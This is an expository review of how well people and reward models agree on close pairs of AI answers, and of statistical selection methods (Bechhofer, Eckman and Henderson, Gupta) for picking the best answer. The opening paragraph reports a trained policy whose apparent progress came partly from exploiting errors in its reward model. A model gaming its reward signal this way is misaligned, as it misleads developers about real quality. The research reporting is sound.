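Another of their experiments also suggests that reward models are less reliable when scoring better answers. They split their votes in half, trained one reward model on each half, and then trained a policy against one of them. Early in training, both reward models gave the policy's answers similar scores. Later, the reward model not used to train the policy gave them lower scores than the other did. Some of the policy's apparent progress had come from errors in the reward model it was trained against.

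In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) measured how a reward model's accuracy depends on how much better judges rate one answer than the other. Judges working for Meta chose between two answers and rated how much better their choice was on a four-point scale. The team trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness. The table shows how often each model agreed with the judges on new pairs from its own category.

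| Judge's rating of the chosen answer | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% |
| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% |

The reward models' 55% accuracy in the last row could be the highest possible. If judges split 55 to 45 on such pairs, no predictor could match more than 55% of their votes.

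These figures show what happens when the gap shrinks, but not that gaps shrink as models improve. Touvron and colleagues tracked ratings over 14 batches totaling more than 1.4 million comparisons. The share of pairs rated "negligibly better, or unsure" rose sharply from batch to batch, while the share rated "significantly better" fell. They attribute this to the model's progress, since judges increasingly had to choose between two equally good answers. But the judges also moved on to harder prompts during the same period, so the model's progress may not be the only cause.

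More recently, *Chasing the Tail* (2025) tested rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading the answers to a prompt. On pairs of answers from Qwen3-8B-Base, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant, the rubrics agreed with a reference judge 66.2% of the time. On pairs from the finished Qwen3-8B, a stronger model, they agreed only 40.3% of the time, which is worse than guessing unless tied rubric scores counted as errors. Revising the rubrics using four pairs of excellent answers raised agreement on the stronger model's pairs to 49.2%. This suggests that part of the problem was in the criteria, which fits Bai and colleagues' point about scarce examples.

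### What people agree on in recent models' answers

Readers of fiction agree very little about which story is better. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology each read 60 pairs of short stories and had to choose the better story in each pair. Each pair came from GPT-5 and GPT-4o, or from DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. Two readers made the same overall choice 51.9% of the time. By the formula above, that corresponds to a typical split of about 60 to 40.

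An older study applied the same criteria to stories, many of them weak, written by people and by models from 2023. Its averaged ratings had a reliability of 0.60, on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with about 0.27 for averages of five readers in the newer study. The two figures are only roughly comparable because readers in the older study scored the stories, while those in the newer study chose between them. Still, the lower reliability in the newer study is consistent with saturation.

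Differences in taste explain part of the low agreement on the stories. One reader chose the reasoning model's story in 80% of pairs and another in 36.7%, a difference that chance would hardly ever produce over 60 pairs. The researchers also cite three pairs on which all seven readers agreed as a sign that readers could recognize a clear difference. That evidence is weaker, because seven readers choosing at random would all agree on about one pair in 60.

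A language model used as a judge preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 of the 60 pairs, while the readers gave those stories 55.2% of their votes. A developer who relied on this judge would have seen no sign that the pairs were close.

Experts comparing long research reports agree more often, though the rate depends on which systems wrote the reports. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had experts rank reports from six systems, with ties allowed. Two experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of pairs, counting a tie against a win as a disagreement. Hwang and colleagues report that the rate rises to 82.9% if such cases get half credit. That figure is doubtful, because half credit on all of the other 45% of pairs would raise the rate only to 77.5%.

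Agreement rose substantially when the comparison included only one strong, one middling and one weak system. This is some of the clearest evidence that closeness in quality itself lowers agreement, because the task and the experts stayed the same.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports higher agreement for the same kind of text, 71.4% on 5,651 pairs of reports, where chance would give about 50%. Experts agreed most about law and science, and least about the arts and daily life. Agreement was 0.50 for law and 0.35 for the arts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

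The researchers treat 71.4% as a practical ceiling for any model trained on these votes, but the true ceiling is probably higher. If every pair split experts about 83 to 17, two experts would agree 71.4% of the time, yet a model that always chose the more popular report would match 83% of their votes. A reward model can therefore have room to improve even when agreement between judges is low.

These studies found disagreement between different people, while *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether people agree with their own earlier judgments. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 answered participants' past questions with and without access to facts about the participants, who then compared the answers. Ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again after three days. They chose the same answer 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 58.6% when they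 had called it slightly better.

With so few repeats, the difference between those two rates could be due to chance, but it follows the same pattern as the Llama 2 results. The researchers left the slight preferences out of training and testing because they had so little trust in them. About 18% of the first judgements were ties even though the researchers had picked pairs with large differences, so ordinary pairs from these models might well tie more often.

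Best-of-n sampling needs a judge that can rank several answers by one model to the same prompt, and these answers are often close in quality. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes a small trial of such judging. Llama 3.3 70B wrote four answers to each of 24 prompts, GPT-4.1 mini scored them, and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference scores. The two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.70 across all the answers, but only 0.29 among answers to the same prompt.

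GPT-4.1 mini could apparently identify which prompts had received good answers, but that doesn't help choose among four answers to the same prompt. It gave tied scores 69.4% of the time and found the best answer 27.4% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick. The sample is tiny, and a better judge might do much better. In a related test, GPT-5 mini reached a correlation of 0.54 among answers to the same prompt.

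A judge can also fail when two answers differ in a large and important way. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) sampled 32 answers per prompt from a single model, on questions with checkable answers, and paired correct answers with incorrect ones. The best reward model picked the correct answer 69% of the time, and only 59% of the time on difficult science questions. Stronger judges now exist, but they may fail in the same way on harder questions. Where answers can be checked, a developer should rule out this kind of failure before treating low accuracy as a sign of saturation.

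Judges can still agree when they compare mathematical proofs by strong models. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), annotators compared recent models' proofs on five qualities, including conciseness. On a substantial fraction of pairs, two annotators independently reached the same clear verdict. Where two proofs were alike in some respect, both annotators tended to record a tie. They agreed on all five qualities when comparing a proof by Gemini 3 Flash with one by Step 3.5 Flash, even though the proofs were of similar length. They disagreed about two other models' proofs for the same problem. These are selected examples, so they show that annotators can agree on such proofs but not how often they do.

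### Whether further training gains less

Bai and colleagues predicted diminishing returns from further training once a policy's answers scored high enough, but their own models had not reached that point. They collected new votes on the latest models' answers and retrained about once a week, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the retrained models. Touvron and colleagues also found that their reward models were still becoming more accurate as votes accumulated, even though a growing share of those votes were between answers close in quality.

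Each additional vote can also add less even if the answers never improve. Bai and colleagues found that reward-model accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of votes, so going from 10,000 votes to 20,000 would help about as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000. A test of saturation therefore has to vary the quality of the answers and not just the number of votes.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) comes close to such a test. It trained an open model with 8 billion parameters on answers by Qwen models of different sizes. When the model learned by imitating single answers, it improved only if they came from a stronger model, and the gains kept growing with that model's strength. When it learned from pairs, it improved even if the preferred answers were no better than its own. Better preferred answers increased these gains until they levelled off. Pairs with preferred answers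 from a model of 3 billion parameters improved it more than imitating a model of 72 billion did.

*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, reports a similar limit. The developers tried to update an older preference dataset by having better models write the answers, but the new data was no better than the old. They got improvements after increasing the contrast between the two answers in each pair. Two strong models may write answers that are too much alike, although a single failed update could have other causes.

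Both results come from open models trained on pairs of answers that other models wrote. The preferred answer in each pair was chosen by a model or by a simple rule, such as preferring the larger model's answer. The results support the claim that making the preferred answer better eventually stops helping unless the rejected answer is clearly worse, but they don't show what new human votes would add to the strongest models of 2026.

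### Where the evidence is strong

The best-supported finding is that people and reward models agree less on close pairs. Several teams found this in chat, fiction and research reports, using different methods. Better models probably produce more close pairs in chat, where Llama 2's batches show the trend, and plausibly in fiction. Mathematical proofs may be an exception.

Strong models now fail less often in mathematics and software, but the gains in medicine, finance and law are small enough that voters in those fields may still often be rejecting a bad answer. The evidence on training is the most limited, and it does not yet justify a general rule that developers should stop collecting votes once their model is good.

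## Selecting the best, or one close enough to it: the indifference zone

When judges disagree about several good answers, nobody can pick the best one with certainty. A chooser can still limit the risk of a poor pick by collecting enough judgements, and can calculate in advance how many are needed. The standard method dates from 1954, when the statistician Robert Bechhofer published a procedure for ranking several populations by their averages after a single round of measurements.

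At the time, researchers who compared several grains or drugs usually tested whether all of them had the same average effect. Rejecting that hypothesis didn't show which one was best, as Hong, Fan and Luo (2021) recount in *Review on Ranking and Selection*, and Bechhofer designed his procedure to find out. Engineers later used the approach to choose among simulated factories and inventory systems. No published study appears to have used it to choose among a model's answers to one prompt, but the same arithmetic applies if judges rate each answer on a numerical scale.

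### Bechhofer's guarantee

Suppose a model has written *k* candidates. A rating is one judge's numerical score for one candidate. Bechhofer treats each rating as the candidate's true quality plus random noise. True quality is the average rating an unlimited number of judges would give the candidate. The noise is normally distributed with a known standard deviation σ (sigma) that is the same for every candidate, and all ratings are independent.

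The chooser sets two numbers in advance: the tolerance δ, and a probability P*, such as 95%. Judges then give each candidate *n* ratings, and the chooser takes the candidate with the highest average. Bechhofer's formula gives the smallest *n* that supports this guarantee:

If the best candidate leads the second best by at least δ, the chooser picks it with probability at least P*.

The indifference zone consists of the situations in which the lead is smaller than δ. Bechhofer assumed that a chooser would not care which of two candidates this close won. Statisticians call the remaining situations the preference zone.

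The guarantee needs a minimum lead because no fixed number of ratings is enough for every lead. Hong and colleagues explain this as a problem in hypothesis testing. With two candidates, A and B, a chooser who wanted to be right 95% of the time, however small the lead, would have to pick A at least 95% of the time when A was slightly better and at most 5% of the time when B was. But such a small change in the candidates' true qualities barely changes the ratings that judges give, so the probability of picking A is about the same in both cases. The chance of being right is therefore about 50% or lower in at least one of them.

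### From the tolerance to the number of ratings

Verheijen (1996) sets out the derivation in *Combining two classical approaches for statistical selection*. The average of *n* ratings has a standard error of σ/√n. Let *x* be the number of standard errors by which the best candidate's average happens to exceed its true quality. A rival whose true quality is lower by *g* then gets a lower average with probability Φ(x + g√n/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Since the rivals' ratings are independent, the chance that all of them end up lower is the product of these probabilities. Averaging over the possible values of *x* gives the probability of a correct selection:

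P(correct selection) = ∫ Φ(x + g₁√n/σ) · … · Φ(x + gₖ₋₁√n/σ) · φ(x) dx

Here g₁ to gₖ₋₁ are the best candidate's leads over its rivals, φ is the standard normal density, and the integral is over all *x*.

The chooser doesn't know the leads, so the formula has to work for the worst case in the preference zone. Each factor in the product gets smaller as the rival gets closer. The probability is therefore lowest when every rival is exactly δ behind the best candidate, which statisticians call the least favourable configuration. All the factors are then equal. Writing *d* for δ√n/σ and setting the probability to P* gives:

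∫ Φ(x + d)^(k−1) · φ(x) dx = P*

A computer or a printed table supplies the *d* that solves this equation. Rearranging d = δ√n/σ then gives the number of ratings per candidate, rounded up:

n = (d · σ / δ)²

With two candidates, the integral simplifies to Φ(d/√2), so for P* = 95%, *d* is 1.645 · √2, or 2.326. The table uses Verheijen's values of *d* for the same P*, with σ = 1 and δ = 0.5 in the formula, so the tolerance is half the standard deviation of a single rating.

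| Candidates | d | Ratings per candidate | Ratings in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.326 | 22 | 44 |
| 4 | 2.916 | 35 | 140 |
| 10 | 3.418 | 47 | 470 |
| 20 | 3.721 | 56 | 1,120 |

Some papers tabulate a different constant. *Selecting the Best System* (Kim and Nelson, 2003) writes the same formula as n = 2h²σ²/δ², where *h* equals d/√2. Anyone who puts *h* into Bechhofer's formula by mistake will collect only half the ratings needed.

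The number of ratings per candidate grows slowly with the number of candidates, and raising the confidence also takes fairly few extra ratings. With four candidates, 25 ratings each are enough for 90% and 58 for 99%. The tolerance has a much larger effect, because halving it quadruples the number of ratings. At a tolerance of 0.25, four candidates need 137 ratings each. If 52% of judges really prefer the first of the two explanations of the sky, the explanations differ by only about 0.07 on this scale, and finding the better one with 95% probability would take 1,076 ratings of each.

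### What the formula assumes

Because the formula is built for the worst case, the chooser's probability of finding the best answer is usually higher than P*. If only one of three rivals is 0.5 behind the best answer and the other two are far worse, the chooser finds the best answer 98% of the time with 35 ratings per answer. Verheijen found a similar effect in simulations of a variant of Bechhofer's procedure, set to pick the best of ten candidates at least 75% of the time if that candidate led by 0.5. When the best candidate led by 1, the procedure picked it in all 500 runs. Kim and Nelson point out that a chooser who checks the ratings as they arrive can often stop much sooner in such cases.

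A wrong value for σ is more dangerous. Verheijen also ran simulations in which the true standard deviation was 1.25 but the design used 1. The procedure then picked only the best candidate in about 63% of runs, instead of the intended 75%. The correct value would have required 44 ratings per candidate rather than 28. Readers of short stories probably differ more in their ratings than readers of proofs, so a σ estimated on one kind of prompt may be too low for another.

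If σ is unknown, no procedure that collects all its ratings in a single round can give Bechhofer's guarantee. Kim and Nelson describe the usual solution, which is to estimate the variance from a first round of ratings and use it to decide how many more to collect. This requires more ratings in total than if σ were known, because the estimate may be wrong.

Having the same judges rate every candidate can reduce the number of ratings needed. A strict judge gives all the answers low ratings, which doesn't affect the differences between them. If half of the variance in ratings comes from differences in strictness, the four candidates in the table need 18 ratings each instead of 35. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for ranking whole models in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*. For a given number of evaluations, testing two models on the same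 items gives the most precise estimate of the difference between them.

### The gap in the guarantee

Verheijen illustrates a weakness of Bechhofer's procedure with a chicken farmer who wants the strain that lays the most eggs. In figures adapted from a real study, four strains average 250.3, 254.7, 278.4 and 278.1 eggs per hen. The procedure selects the third strain, but Verheijen doubts that anyone could convince the farmer that it is really better than the fourth.

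The farmer may not mind, if a few eggs either way make no difference to the business. But he would still want to know that the procedure had not picked a much worse strain. Bechhofer's guarantee does not assure him of this, because it applies only when the best strain is ahead of all the others by at least δ. If the top two strains are closer than that, the guarantee does not cover any part of the result, including the chance of picking one of the two bad strains.

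Eckman and Henderson (2018) make this their main objection in *Guarantees on the Probability of Good Selection*. They argue that choosers will often be inside the indifference zone, especially with many candidates. Searching for good candidates makes this more likely, because the later ones tend to be increasingly similar in quality. Eckman and Henderson were writing about simulated systems, but the same applies to a strong model that writes many answers to one prompt.

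Sampling more answers improves the best one available, but it also makes Bechhofer's guarantee less likely to apply, because the best answer's lead over the second best tends to shrink. As a rough calculation, suppose the true quality of a model's answers to a prompt is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, so that answers differ less from each other than judges' ratings of a single answer do. The best of four answers then leads the second best by 0.37 on average, and the best of ten leads by only 0.27. Both averages are inside the indifference zone if the tolerance is 0.5.

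The chooser has no practical way to check whether the guarantee applies, because confirming that the best candidate leads by δ would require measuring the differences that the procedure was supposed to save the chooser from measuring.

Eckman and Henderson also object to what δ means in the guarantee. Most people read it as the smallest difference worth detecting, but formally it only defines when the guarantee holds. A cautious chooser might therefore set δ well below the loss they would accept, so that the guarantee applies more often. With four candidates, someone who could accept a loss of 0.5 but sets δ to 0.1 would collect 851 ratings per candidate when 35 would be enough.

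### Good selection

Eckman and Henderson's alternative is to guarantee a good selection:

Whatever the true qualities, the chooser picks a candidate less than δ worse than the best with probability at least P*.

In the guarantee of good selection, δ is the chooser's actual tolerance, and the guarantee applies in every case. With four answers and a δ of 0.5, if two of them fall short of the best by less than 0.5, picking either of those or the best is a success. If none of them does, only the best is acceptable, so the guarantee includes Bechhofer's as a special case. Eckman and Henderson count a candidate that falls short by exactly δ as bad, so that the two guarantees agree at that boundary.

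Machine-learning researchers call this idea "probably approximately correct" (PAC) selection. "Probably" refers to P*, and "approximately correct" means within δ of the best. The idea comes from work on multi-armed bandits, problems named after a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts. According to Hong and colleagues, bandit researchers usually assume that scores have fixed limits or tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, while statisticians who work on selection usually assume normally distributed scores with unknown variance.

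The probability in both guarantees describes what would happen over many repetitions with the same candidates. Eckman and Henderson consider this a possible drawback because a decision-maker may run a procedure only once. But a chat service that used a procedure with a 95% guarantee on each of 100,000 prompts could expect at least 95,000 good selections, although it would not know which ones they were.

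Neither guarantee limits how bad the selection can be in the remaining 5% of cases. Eckman and Henderson acknowledge this and mention limiting the expected shortfall from the best candidate as a possible stricter goal. An expected shortfall of at most 0.025 would guarantee a good selection with 95% probability at a tolerance of 0.5, because losses of 0.5 or more in over 5% of cases would push the average above 0.025. They note that guaranteeing a good selection this way is very demanding.

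Bechhofer's own procedure is unlikely to pick a very bad answer as long as the ratings reflect quality. With 35 ratings per answer and σ = 1, an answer 1 point worse than the best would get the higher average about once in 70,000 tries.

### Why the first guarantee does not imply the second

A procedure that finds a clear winner can do worse when several candidates are good, even though it then has more ways to succeed. Eckman and Henderson show this in a longer paper from the same year, *Fixed-Confidence, Fixed-Tolerance Guarantees for Selection-of-the-Best Procedures*, by constructing a deliberately perverse procedure for three or more candidates. The chooser collects more ratings than Bechhofer requires and compares the two highest averages. If the leader is clearly ahead, the chooser takes it. If the top two are close, the chooser discards both and picks at random from the rest.

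For four answers with σ = 1, δ = 0.5 and P* = 95%, one version of this procedure uses 86 ratings per answer and treats a lead of more than 0.18 as clear. When the best answer is truly better by at least 0.5, its average has a clear lead at least 95% of the time, so Bechhofer's guarantee holds. But if two answers are equally good and the other two are worse by 1, the good answers' averages are within 0.18 of each other 77% of the time. The chooser then rejects both and selects a bad answer. The probability of a good selection is 23%, compared with 50% for choosing among the four at random.

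Nobody would choose answers this way, but the example shows that Bechhofer's guarantee alone does not imply good selection. A proof that a particular procedure achieves good selection must also use some other property of that procedure.

Eckman and Henderson give a short proof for Bechhofer's own procedure. Call a candidate bad if it is worse than the best by δ or more, and imagine lowering every good candidate except the best until it is exactly δ behind. The best candidate now leads all the others by at least δ, so its average is the highest, and therefore above every bad candidate's, with probability at least P*. Lowering the good candidates did not affect the ratings of the best candidate or the bad ones, because all ratings are independent. The best candidate's average is therefore also above every bad candidate's with probability at least P* in the original situation. Whenever that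 happens, the chooser can't pick a bad candidate, because the best one has a higher average.

Fabian (1962) proved in *On Multiple Decision Methods for Ranking Population Means* that a user of Bechhofer's method could draw a stronger conclusion with the same probability. As Eckman and Henderson restate it, the chosen candidate falls short of the best by at most δ minus the observed lead (the difference between the two highest averages), or by zero if the lead is δ or more. Suppose the farmer's experiment was large enough for a tolerance of 5 eggs. The third strain's average was ahead by 0.3, so he could conclude with confidence P* that it is at most 4.7 eggs worse than the best strain, which is more useful to him than an argument about which of the two leading strains is really better.

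The proof fails for procedures that drop weak candidates early, because one candidate's quality then affects how many ratings the others get. Eckman and Henderson retell an example by the statistician Anthony Hayter. Three candidates get a few ratings each, and the two with the highest averages stay in. Those two then get so many more ratings that the better one nearly always wins. If the weakest candidate improves a little, it will eliminate the best one in the first round more often, and the second best will win more often as a result.

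The example shows only that the obvious way to prove that such a procedure makes good selections would not work. The procedure may still make good selections. Eckman and Henderson report that two published proofs for well-known procedures of this kind are wrong, and they leave open whether those procedures provide the guarantee. This matters to developers of language models because it's natural to let a reward model narrow 16 answers down to two and have people compare only those. If the reward model removes a good answer in the first step, even perfect judging in the second can't bring it back.

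The two guarantees are easy to confuse. In their review of earlier work, Zouhar and colleagues credit Bechhofer's 1954 paper with requiring a choice at most δ below the best with a set probability. That is good selection, but Bechhofer stated the other guarantee. The confusion also appears in operations research, where *Distributionally Robust Selection of the Best* (2019) treats both guarantees as part of the indifference-zone approach, though it defines them separately. This is harmless for Bechhofer's own procedure, which provides both, but a developer who adopts a newer indifference-zone method should check which of the two its designers have proved.

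### A bound for scores between 0 and 1

Bechhofer's formula relies on normal noise with a known standard deviation. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, a chooser can get a guarantee of good selection without knowing anything else about them. With α (alpha) for the accepted probability of a bad selection, so that P* = 1 − α, the number of ratings per candidate is:

n = (2 / δ²) · ln(2k / α)

The chooser again takes the candidate with the highest average. Eckman and Henderson use this method, which bandit researchers call the naive algorithm, to illustrate how proofs of good selection work.

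The proof starts with one bad candidate, whose true quality is at least δ below the best. Its average can be the highest only if it is too high by at least δ/2 or the best candidate's average is too low by at least δ/2. If both errors were smaller than that, the best candidate's average would still be higher.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result from 1963, limits how often an average can be that far off. For *n* independent scores between 0 and 1, the probability that their average misses its true value by at least *t* in a given direction is no more than e^(−2nt²). With t = δ/2, this is e^(−nδ²/2). Adding the two ways to go wrong gives:

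P(the bad candidate beats the best) ≤ 2 · e^(−nδ²/2)

Substituting the formula for *n* turns the right-hand side into α/k. At most k − 1 candidates are bad, so the probability that any of them beats the best is at most (k − 1) · α/k, which is less than α.

For four answers, a tolerance of 0.05 and α = 0.05, the formula gives 800 · ln 160, or about 4,060 ratings per answer and more than 16,000 in total. Bechhofer's formula, which assumes normally distributed scores, gives at most 851 ratings per answer. That maximum applies when the standard deviation is 0.5, the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1, which occurs only if half the scores are 0 and half are 1.

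| Method for four answers, δ = 0.05, 95% | Ratings per answer |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality, applied to each average | 4,061 |
| Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the difference between averages | 1,638 |
| Bechhofer's formula, σ = 0.5 | 851 |
| Bechhofer's formula, σ = 0.2 | 137 |

The first two rows show that most of the excess comes from a shortcut in the proof. Splitting δ into two halves keeps the argument simple, but it counts many cases in which one average is too high by δ/2 and the other is accurate, even though the best candidate still wins. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the difference between the two averages avoids this and reduces the requirement to n = ln((k − 1)/α) / δ². The remaining difference between 1,638 and 851 arises mainly because the inequality must hold for every possible distribution of scores, which makes it looser than the exact normal probability.

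The last row matters most in practice. If judges mostly give scores between 0.6 and 1, the standard deviation may be closer to 0.2 than to 0.5, and the normal-theory formula then requires only a thirtieth as many ratings as the simple bound. The bound doesn't use the standard deviation, so it still holds when the chooser has no idea how scores vary, or when scores are so skewed that a normal approximation would be doubtful. With dozens of ratings per answer, averages are usually close enough to normal for the normal-theory formula to work, if the estimate of σ is sound.

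When judges only mark each answer as acceptable or not, the scores are 0 or 1, and their standard deviation can be near 0.5. *Selecting the Best One of Several Binomial Populations* (1957) extended Bechhofer's guarantee to such yes-or-no outcomes and included tables for 2, 3, 4 and 10 candidates. The smallest tolerance in the tables is a 5-percentage-point difference in success rate. According to Eckman and Henderson, this procedure also guarantees good selection.

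### Choosing the tolerance

All of these formulas take δ as given. Verheijen writes that choosing a reasonable value "remains a problem", and that experimenters have to rely on expert opinion and other information to do it. Eggs and factory output are at least measured in units with a clear meaning, so a farmer can work out what five more eggs per hen are worth. Few people could say what half a standard deviation of answer quality is worth to them.

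Win probabilities are probably the easiest unit for model answers. A chooser can imagine people comparing the selected answer with the best one side by side, and decide how large a majority for the best would still be acceptable. The table converts some possible majorities into the other units, and its last column gives the number of ratings per answer that Bechhofer's formula requires for four answers at 95%. The conversion assumes that judges prefer the answer they would rate higher, and that their ratings of the two answers vary independently.

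| Judges who would prefer the best answer | Tolerance in standard deviations of a rating | Bradley–Terry gap | Ratings per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.18 | 0.20 | 270 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.41 | 67 |
| 64% | 0.50 | 0.57 | 35 |
| 70% | 0.74 | 0.85 | 16 |

The same formula gives the tolerance for a fixed budget. With ten ratings for each of four answers, the tolerance is 0.92, so the guarantee still allows choosing an answer when 74% of judges would prefer the best one. With one rating each, that share rises to 98%. A single round of ratings can therefore rule out answers that almost everyone dislikes, but it is nearly useless for choosing among good ones.

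Reward-model scores are a poor unit for δ unless the developer checks them against votes. Some reward models are overconfident and others use a different scale, so a tolerance of 0.5 would mean something different for each.

Developers who compare whole models can state δ as a difference in accuracy. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) uses an indifference margin of 2 percentage points to focus on differences that matter in practice, not just those that are statistically detectable. A 2-point difference means 20,000 more wrong answers per million queries, which might be acceptable for film trivia but not for drug doses.

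Another option is to drop δ and accept any candidate in, say, the top quarter. Eckman and Henderson advise against this because ranks don't measure how far apart the candidates are. With 16 answers to a coding problem, the top quarter might contain one program that works and three that don't. On another prompt, all 16 might be equally good, and finding the top quarter would waste ratings.

The people who will use the answers, not the judges, are in the best position to set δ, because they bear the loss. A chat service could show a sample of users pairs of answers whose gap it has already measured, and ask whether they would mind getting the worse one. It would probably need different values of δ for different kinds of prompts. Someone who wants a birthday poem may not mind getting an answer when 70% of people would prefer the best one, but a lawyer checking a contract might.

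Some flaws should disqualify an answer even if they barely lower its average rating. If judges rate overall quality, a wrong dose in an otherwise excellent answer might lower its average by less than δ, and the procedure would treat it as good enough. A developer should reject such answers before the ratings start and apply δ only to the rest. An average also doesn't show whether users' tastes are divided. The two replies about potatoes could have the same average rating, though each would suit only half the users.

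The chooser should set δ before seeing any ratings. Bechhofer's formula requires this, since *n* depends on δ. If the chooser looks at the averages first and then picks a δ wide enough to declare the leader good, they can no longer rely on the stated probability.

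## Keeping every answer that may be the best: subset selection

Bechhofer's formula gives the number of ratings to collect, but often the ratings already exist and there is no money for more. Shanti Gupta proposed a method for this situation in his 1956 doctoral thesis and developed it in a 1965 paper. In this method, which statisticians call subset selection, the chooser keeps every candidate that could still be the best instead of naming a winner. No published study appears to have used it on several answers to one prompt, so the examples with answers below are illustrations.

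### Gupta's rule

Gupta and Panchapakesan (1971), in *On Multiple Decision (Subset Selection) Procedures*, describe the goal as a set that contains the best candidate with probability at least P*, whatever the true qualities are, and that is as small as possible. Unlike Bechhofer's guarantee, this one does not need a minimum lead. If each candidate has *n* ratings with standard deviation σ, the rule is:

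keep a candidate if its average ≥ highest average − d · σ / √n

Suppose four answers have 25 ratings each, σ is 1, and the averages are 8.2, 8.0, 7.9 and 7.1. For four candidates and a P* of 95%, *d* is 2.916, so the allowed shortfall is 2.916 / 5, or 0.58. The cut-off is 7.62, so the chooser keeps the first three answers and drops the fourth.

The 95% applies to the set as a whole. *Revisiting Subset Selection* (Eckman, Plumlee and Nelson, 2020) describes a Bayesian version that also gives each candidate a probability of being the best. The chooser adds candidates in order of that probability until the total passes 95%. If the chooser starts with no opinion about the answers, the ratings above give the first three probabilities of 69%, 21% and 10%, and the fourth almost none, so this version also keeps three.

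If σ is unknown, the chooser can estimate it from the same ratings and use a slightly larger *d*, whereas Bechhofer's guarantee would then require a second round. Eckman and colleagues also give a slightly more cautious version for candidates with different numbers of ratings, which would allow a shortfall of 0.60 in the example.

Before Gupta, Seal (1955) had suggested a family of such rules in *On a Class of Decision Procedures for Ranking Means of Normal Populations*. They compare each candidate with a weighted mix of the others' averages, and Gupta's rule puts all the weight on the highest one. According to Gupta and Panchapakesan, when one candidate is better than the rest and the rest are equal, Gupta's rule keeps fewer candidates than equal weights do, unless the lead is very small.

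### One constant, two uses

The constant *d* in Gupta's rule is the same as in Bechhofer's sample-size formula. Gupta's rule drops the best candidate only if some rival's average is higher by more than *d* standard errors, which is most likely when every rival is just as good. In Bechhofer's worst case, the best candidate is truly better than every rival by *d* standard errors. Gupta's rule allows a candidate with no true lead the same margin, so that candidate is as likely to be kept as Bechhofer's is to have the highest average.

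Bechhofer sets d · σ / √n equal to the tolerance and solves for *n*. Gupta takes *n* as given, and d · σ / √n is then the largest difference the ratings leave undecided. A developer with 25 ratings per answer, instead of the 35 needed for a tolerance of 0.5, can still use Gupta's rule, but it will keep answers up to 0.58 behind the leader.

Kim and Nelson show that the same ratings can also be used to calculate an upper limit on how far each candidate falls short of the best. The limits in the table all hold at once with 95% confidence. The last column gives the share of judges who would prefer the best answer to the candidate if the shortfall were equal to the limit.

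| Average rating | Kept? | Largest plausible shortfall | Judges who would prefer the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.2 | Yes | 0.38 | 61% |
| 8.0 | Yes | 0.78 | 71% |
| 7.9 | Yes | 0.88 | 73% |
| 7.1 | No | 1.68 | 88% |

A poor answer can stay in the set because too few people have rated it. With five ratings per answer, the allowed shortfall would be 1.30, and the answer with an average of 7.1 would stay in too.

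### What more ratings can settle

If the averages stayed the same as ratings accumulated, the set would shrink like this:

| Ratings per answer | Allowed shortfall | Answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.30 | 4 |
| 25 | 0.58 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 2 |
| 225 | 0.19 | 1 |

In practice the averages change as ratings are added, and the set shrinks to one only if the answers really differ. Suppose two of the four answers are equally good and the other two are much worse. The rule then keeps both good ones 96% of the time, whether each has 25 ratings or 25,000, because the allowed shortfall shrinks at the same rate as the chance differences between averages. Gupta and Panchapakesan report that the expected size of the set is largest when all the candidates are equal. It is then k · P*, which is 3.8 answers out of four, or 15.2 out of 16.

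Answers that differ only slightly take many ratings to separate. With the 1,076 ratings each that Bechhofer's formula requires for the two explanations of the sky, Gupta's rule would still keep the worse one about half the time. Dropping it 95% of the time would take about 4,300 ratings of each. Gupta's rule needs more ratings because it drops an answer only when the other is so far ahead that the first could no longer plausibly be the best, while Bechhofer's method simply picks the answer that finishes ahead.

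Eckman and colleagues point out that a decision-maker can tell from the set's size whether several candidates are nearly as good as the best. This works only if the allowed shortfall is small compared with the tolerance. Otherwise, a large set may just mean there are too few ratings.

### Getting to a smaller set

A chooser who would accept any answer close to the best can drop more candidates. *Some generalized subset selection procedures* discusses van der Laan's variant, in which the set only has to contain a candidate within a stated distance of the best. Kim and Nelson describe a screening rule that subtracts this tolerance from the allowed shortfall. In the example, a tolerance of 0.5 reduces the allowed shortfall from 0.58 to 0.08, so only the leader remains. At 35 ratings per answer, the allowed shortfall falls to zero, and the chooser takes the answer with the highest average, as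 in Bechhofer's procedure.

*A Restricted Subset Selection Approach to Ranking and Selection Problems* (Santner, 1975) studies another approach, limiting the size of the set directly. A limit makes Gupta's original guarantee impossible. If four answers are equally good and one is labeled "best", no rule that keeps only two can guarantee more than a 50% chance of including it. *Restricted Subset Selection Procedures for Simulation* (1989) therefore guarantees only that the set will contain a candidate within δ of the best. The user picks a limit small enough to leave money for studying the remaining candidates more closely.

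*Indifference-Zone Subset Selection Procedures* (Chen, 2007) generalizes the goal to selecting a set of fixed size that contains at least a given number of the top candidates. For example, a developer could ask for four answers out of 16 that include at least two of the best three. The guarantee again requires a gap, in this case between the third-best and fourth-best answers.

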